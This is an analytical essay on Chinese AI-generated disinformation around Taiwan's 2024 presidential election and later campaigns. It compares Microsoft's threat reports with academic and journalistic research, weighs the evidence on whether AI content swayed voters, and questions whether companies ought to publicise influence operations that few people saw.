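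Taiwan's Investigation Bureau traced how such videos reached local users. People uploaded them to YouTube, Facebook and other platforms, and Facebook pages, some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, boosted them. The videos then entered Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and neighbourhood affairs. Microsoft's analysts did not describe this step. It matters more than the choice of software because people in such groups may trust a post from a fellow member more than one from an unknown account.

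The same rumour about Lai spread as a forged document. On 7 January an anonymous user of BreachForums, a site for hackers, posted a DNA test that supposedly proved he had an illegitimate child. Its columns of figures did not line up, and it lacked the conclusion a laboratory would normally include. ASPI found nearly 20,000 mentions of the claim by fake accounts, more than 13,000 of them on the eve of the election. It attributed them to a Chinese network that usually posed as Indian citizens, and judged this network more sophisticated than Spamouflage. *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* (Hung, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a KMT legislative candidate and a former legislator repeated the claim in public. ASPI reported no use of AI in the forgery, and Microsoft left out the network that spread the claim because it focused on AI content.

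### Was this the first time?

Microsoft wrote that Taiwan's election was the first time its threat analysts had "witnessed" a state using AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Watts repeated the claim almost word for word. It covers only cases that Microsoft had seen and could attribute to a state.

A fake doesn't disprove such a claim if no one knows who made it. In the discussion GIJN reported, Jiore Craig of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, mentioned political deepfakes in Slovakia, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. Slovakia voted in September 2023, more than three months before Taiwan, but Craig did not attribute any of the deepfakes to a state.

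An earlier case in Taiwan's campaign came on 16 August 2023, when several news organisations received an email with a 58-second recording. In it, Ko seemed to criticise Lai's visit to the United States and to say that Lai's team had paid people to welcome him. Ko's party denied that he had said it. Nine days later the Investigation Bureau announced that the recording was very probably a deepfake, but Hung and colleagues do not report that anyone identified the sender. If the Chinese state was responsible, it was using AI content in this election months before the winter increase that Microsoft described. An altered video of Lai, also from an obscure source, followed in November.

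In December, an AI-generated video of Xi Jinping advising Taiwanese voters to "cherish the right to vote" circulated on TikTok. One of the first accounts to post it regularly mocked Xi, and Li thought the video was originally satire. Other users then added captions that made Xi appear to support the KMT and TPP candidates. An analyst who saw only the captioned copies might well have taken the video for propaganda from Beijing.

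Researchers did attribute some earlier cases to China, but most of these fall outside Microsoft's claim because they had no clear connection to an election. Butler lists the anchors of 2022, AI images attacking American leaders that Mandiant reported in March 2023, and another AI presenter that May. Spamouflage also posted a video before the 2022 midterms that portrayed voting as a waste of time, but Butler does not say that it involved AI.

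The claim is harder to defend under Microsoft's own definitions. Microsoft defined AI content as any media that AI had generated or enhanced, which would include a profile photograph, and Chinese networks had used AI-generated faces for years. It also described the sockpuppets of 2022 as an effort to influence the midterms, so if even one of them had such a face, Taiwan was not the first case. The AI memes of summer 2023 pose a similar problem, because they criticised the Biden administration a little over a year before a presidential election. Microsoft evidently did not count them as an attempt to influence that election, but it did not explain its criteria.

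## Did the content sway anyone, and how have the reports held up?

In a heading of the April 2024 report, MTAC wrote "AI surges (but fails to sway)". At the end of the report, Microsoft wrote that the content's impact on audiences "remains low" but that China's experiments "may prove effective down the line". Clint Watts was more careful in his Microsoft blog post, writing that there was "little evidence" the efforts had swayed opinion. His wording means only that nobody had found an effect, which is easier to defend than saying there was none, because Microsoft did not report any attempt to measure what voters thought.

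The report's most specific evidence of low impact is that YouTube removed the fake Terry Gou audio before many people had seen it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) seems to contradict this. It describes an AI-generated video, released on Taiwan's election day, in which a former rival appeared to endorse a candidate, and reports that it received hundreds of thousands of views. If this was the Gou recording, copies may have survived on other platforms after YouTube deleted the originals. Even so, the view count doesn't tell us whether the video swayed anyone.

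Lai's victory doesn't prove that the propaganda had no effect, either. He won a three-way race with about 40% of the vote, so he could have lost some support to the propaganda and still come first. His party, the DPP, also lost control of the legislature. Niven (2024), in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War*, adds that hurting the DPP at the polls is only one of Beijing's aims, and that one election is only part of a longer information war.

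At a meeting in Washington in April 2024, Taiwanese fact-checkers and researchers discussed Taiwan's election. The German Marshall Fund's report on the meeting, *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*, attributes Beijing's failure partly to the KMT's limited popularity, which AI content could hardly have changed. It also says that China may have influenced opinion on other subjects. In a poll by IORG, a Taiwanese research group, more than half of TikTok users thought that President Tsai's pro-American position had provoked China, compared with 38% of non-users. TikTok may have persuaded some of them, but people who already held that view may be more likely to use TikTok.

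### What researchers measured in Taiwan

Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND and the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, came closest to measuring an effect. He studied an altered version of *On the Road*, a campaign video Lai released at the start of January 2024. Someone had used AI to change Lai's voice and lip movements so he seemed to admit to having an illegitimate child and to worry about a sex scandal. On 9 January, four days before the vote, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok posted the altered video at the same time. Hundreds of Facebook accounts and groups then shared it, and similar videos spread on the messaging app Line.

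The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), which summarises Wang's study, gets two dates wrong. It places the mass distribution in January 2025, "about two weeks" before the election. It also dates the altered video's first appearance to November 2023, before the original came out, perhaps because of an earlier fake with the same theme.

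Wang found that public interest in the rumour jumped after 9 January and drew attention away from Lai's policies and poll numbers. He found no significant change in public opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated him more negatively than before. The foundation doesn't give the size of this drop or of the sample. The drop was probably small, since nearly 60% of voters chose one of Lai's opponents, and a large drop among so many people should have lowered his overall rating unless his own supporters had rated him more highly.

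The altered video may not have caused the drop. A comparison of ratings before and after 9 January also reflects everything else that happened in those days, including the forged DNA test, which spread the same rumour, and the "Secret History" videos. Partisans' opinions also tend to harden as an election approaches. Isolating the video's effect would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who didn't. Even if the video did cause the drop, it may not have lost Lai any votes, because the people it affected already preferred someone else.

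Other research also suggests such material mostly reached people inclined to believe it. *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election*, a peer-reviewed study that Wang co-wrote, examined misinformation on Line, Facebook and the Taiwanese forum PTT. Most of it appeared in groups friendly to China.

Martin Wendiggensen was more sceptical about AI. In *The Real AI Race* (2025), prepared for a talk at a security conference, he used AI software to analyse a large body of video footage, news articles and social media posts from the election. He found no significant AI disinformation campaign from China, and concluded that AI content had minimal impact because few people engaged with it. He thought the real influence came from Taiwanese billionaires with financial ties to China, whose media outlets favoured Beijing-friendly parties and reached millions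 of viewers. That is a far larger audience than any AI anchor is known to have had, but it doesn't show that the outlets changed anyone's mind, since viewers may choose a channel because they already agree with it.

Microsoft's "surge" and Wendiggensen's "no significant campaign" can both be true, because Microsoft was describing output and Wendiggensen judged significance largely by engagement. A network that goes from ten videos a week to several hundred has surged, even if nobody watches them. ASPI counted hundreds of "Secret History" videos but judged the impact minimal.

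Others in Taiwan also noticed the increase in output. The *2024 Jan W1 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) records a significant number of scandal videos that week that may have been AI-generated. Wang found more than 20 new YouTube channels whose virtual anchors read out Chinese state media's attacks on DPP politicians. However, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation describes the role of AI content in the disinformation as minor.

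Interviews from the time of the vote suggest that it may be a mistake to look for persuasion by a single fake. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Taiwan, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials. Madeleine Daepp, the lead author, works for Microsoft's research arm. The interviewees had expected deepfakes but saw relatively few. They thought the propagandists mainly wanted to make certain opinions look more common than they were. AI helps because it can reword one message many times, which makes the copies harder for people and software to recognise. Neither Wang nor Wendiggensen tested whether Taiwanese voters formed a false idea of what their neighbours believed.

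Doublethink Lab, the group Niven works for, described how hard this is to test at a press conference on 19 January 2024. Taiwan News reported that the group's analysts saw Chinese activity growing, with December as the turning point, and more use of influencers and generative AI. Jerry Yu, a senior analyst, said that China was trying to "create volume for belief". But the analysts admitted that they could not reliably separate manipulation from genuine opinion, so they left open how much influence China had had. A Taiwanese influencer who repeats a claim from a Chinese account may have been paid, may have been persuaded, or may already have believed it.

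### Should companies publicise weak operations?

If hardly anyone saw the content, publicising it may do more harm than good. Microsoft's report reached newspaper readers through articles such as The Hill's *China’s AI-driven election meddling in Taiwan points to 2024 risks in US*, whose headline did not mention that the meddling had failed. Daepp and colleagues found that the term "deepfakes" strongly shaped what fact-checkers and officials expected, and therefore which countermeasures they prioritised. Loud warnings about AI fakes could also increase the "liar's dividend", even if the fakes themselves go unseen. Jao (2026), in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes this dividend as the ability to dismiss genuine evidence as fake because fakes have become easy to make.

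A second complaint is that outsiders can't check companies' reports, though they once could to some extent. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024, and platforms often gave researchers the posts they had removed. Renée DiResta, who worked there, recalls that the researchers' evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't. Wang wants social media companies to disclose manipulation instead of deleting it immediately, so the public can learn to recognise it and researchers can study it.

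Microsoft defended its reports in 2023, writing that they "serve to warn our customers and the global community", and called for more cooperation between companies. ASPI made a stronger case for early warning, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party was likely to improve its tactics and use them on more divided electorates, where they might work better. The German Marshall Fund says early detection and countermeasures probably helped limit the campaigns in Taiwan, though it doubts that Beijing would devote the same resources to other countries' elections.

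The early-warning argument is reasonable but hard to test, because the harm doesn't happen if the warning works or if the danger was never serious. The argument also doesn't explain why Microsoft left out view counts. Including them wouldn't have delayed the warning, and readers could have judged the danger for themselves.

China's embassy in Washington dismissed both reports, but the Chinese government has not answered the evidence in detail. In March 2024, before the second report appeared, Fortune (2024) published foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin's reply to questions about fake videos in Taiwan's election. He said that his government did not comment on fake videos and opposed interference in other countries' internal affairs, and he called the election "a local affair of China". His statement did not rule out interference in Taiwan, because it treated Taiwan as part of China.

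### The forecasts for the 2024 elections

Microsoft predicted that China would "at a minimum" create and amplify AI content to benefit its position in the Indian, South Korean and American elections. This was a safe prediction because Chinese accounts were already making such content about American politics, and one AI-generated meme per country would have fulfilled it.

South Korea voted on 10 April 2024, six days after Microsoft's post. Microsoft had reason to expect some activity there because Spamouflage had published hundreds of Korean-language posts about Japan's release of treated nuclear wastewater and had amplified the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung. But there is little public evidence about Chinese AI content in the election, so this part of the forecast remains largely untested.

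By January, ASPI had found that some of the Chinese-run accounts aimed at Taiwanese voters were also attacking the Indian government and its ruling party, the BJP, though it did not say that these posts used AI. The 37 people whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed in India just after the election described AI mostly as a tool used by Indians. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, said that people had expected a "scorched earth future" but had got voter outreach and political memes. The BJP lost its majority and Lai won in Taiwan, but neither result is good evidence of whether Chinese propaganda worked.

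There is more evidence from the United States. In May 2024, *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, followed up 85 accounts that Meta had traced to China, some of which claimed to be in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of about 4,000 people. These accounts and others in the wider network had an average of 67 followers, and most received very little engagement. One used a photograph of a person that was apparently stolen from LinkedIn rather than generated with AI.

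In July, DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) described an operation in which ten accounts wrote original posts and 165 bots spread them. The bots reposted or quoted the account they promoted most 1,938 times in a year, about five times a day.

Microsoft published further warnings as the American election approached. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Securing US Elections from AI-Enhanced Foreign Influence* cites one about Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations, and adds that such states were using AI to amplify disinformation. China tried to reach American voters in 2024, as Microsoft had forecast, but neither Stanford nor DFRLab found that it reached many.

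### More output in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft also predicted that AI content might become more effective, but gave no deadline. Chinese operators have continued to make such content. According to SC Media's *China drives mounting cyberattacks, disinformation against Taiwan* (2025), Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported that an online troll army was spreading AI-generated memes and videos. The research group FactLink saw growing use of AI in influence campaigns around Taiwan's 2025 votes on whether to recall sitting legislators. But in TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan’s Democracy*, the group could not confirm that these campaigns had altered the results.

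AI videos also promoted Cheng Li-wun in the KMT's leadership race that year. ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* makes a good case for coordination, because many channels adopted the same format within about a week of her announcement. This evidence doesn't identify the organiser, who may have been Taiwanese.

Language models have probably improved the quality of some propaganda too. In 2026 Wang's team found part of an AI prompt in the editing history of an article on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. Jao reports that the prompt called for a version of no more than 500 words in traditional characters, for Taiwanese readers. Someone had deleted the line within two minutes of publication. A prompt like this lets propagandists avoid, with almost no effort, the simplified characters that were a clue in the countdown memes.

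Most accounts have not gained an audience by looking more human. Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, studied Russian and Chinese accounts that used AI for pictures and probably for translation, and that paused between posts as a person would. According to VPN Central's summary, *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, a typical account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. About 15 accounts a year did much better, with tens of thousands of followers each, but these were pro-Russian.

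OpenAI can read what operators ask its models to do, which gives it evidence that Microsoft lacked in 2023. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thought the group's operators probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Its users wrote like people connected with China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

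Besides making pictures, the operators had ChatGPT write comments in several languages, edit their work reports and produce code to automate logins on several platforms. This is a clear advance on the AI images of 2023, at least in production. But OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread. The posts had stayed on one platform, and most had drawn little or no engagement. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy told Reuters it was not familiar with the research but opposed "groundless attacks or smears".

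On 27 August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) repeated the suspicion in its headline, but the article stressed that the opposition to data centres was real. In one survey, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the winter. Experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* had already said in June that any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

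Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked X's claim by searching an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag in X's screenshots. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had received any engagement. He also concluded that this was the campaign OpenAI had reported in June, so the two announcements should count as one attempt at Chinese propaganda. "No real humans saw these posts," Linvill said. That slightly overstates the evidence, because people can see a post without liking it, and a search for one hashtag may have missed other accounts. Still, X's announcement had 3.2 million views, almost certainly far more than the posts it exposed.

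Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. OpenAI and the businesses of Elon Musk, who owns X, all need data centres. That interest is a good reason to ask for the data, but it doesn't make the findings false. OpenAI reported that the campaign had failed, although a successful one would have been a more convenient explanation for public hostility to data centres.

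DiResta returned to the question in October 2026. By then, Iranian propagandists were using Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor at Russia's Sputnik was using it to produce articles. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion.
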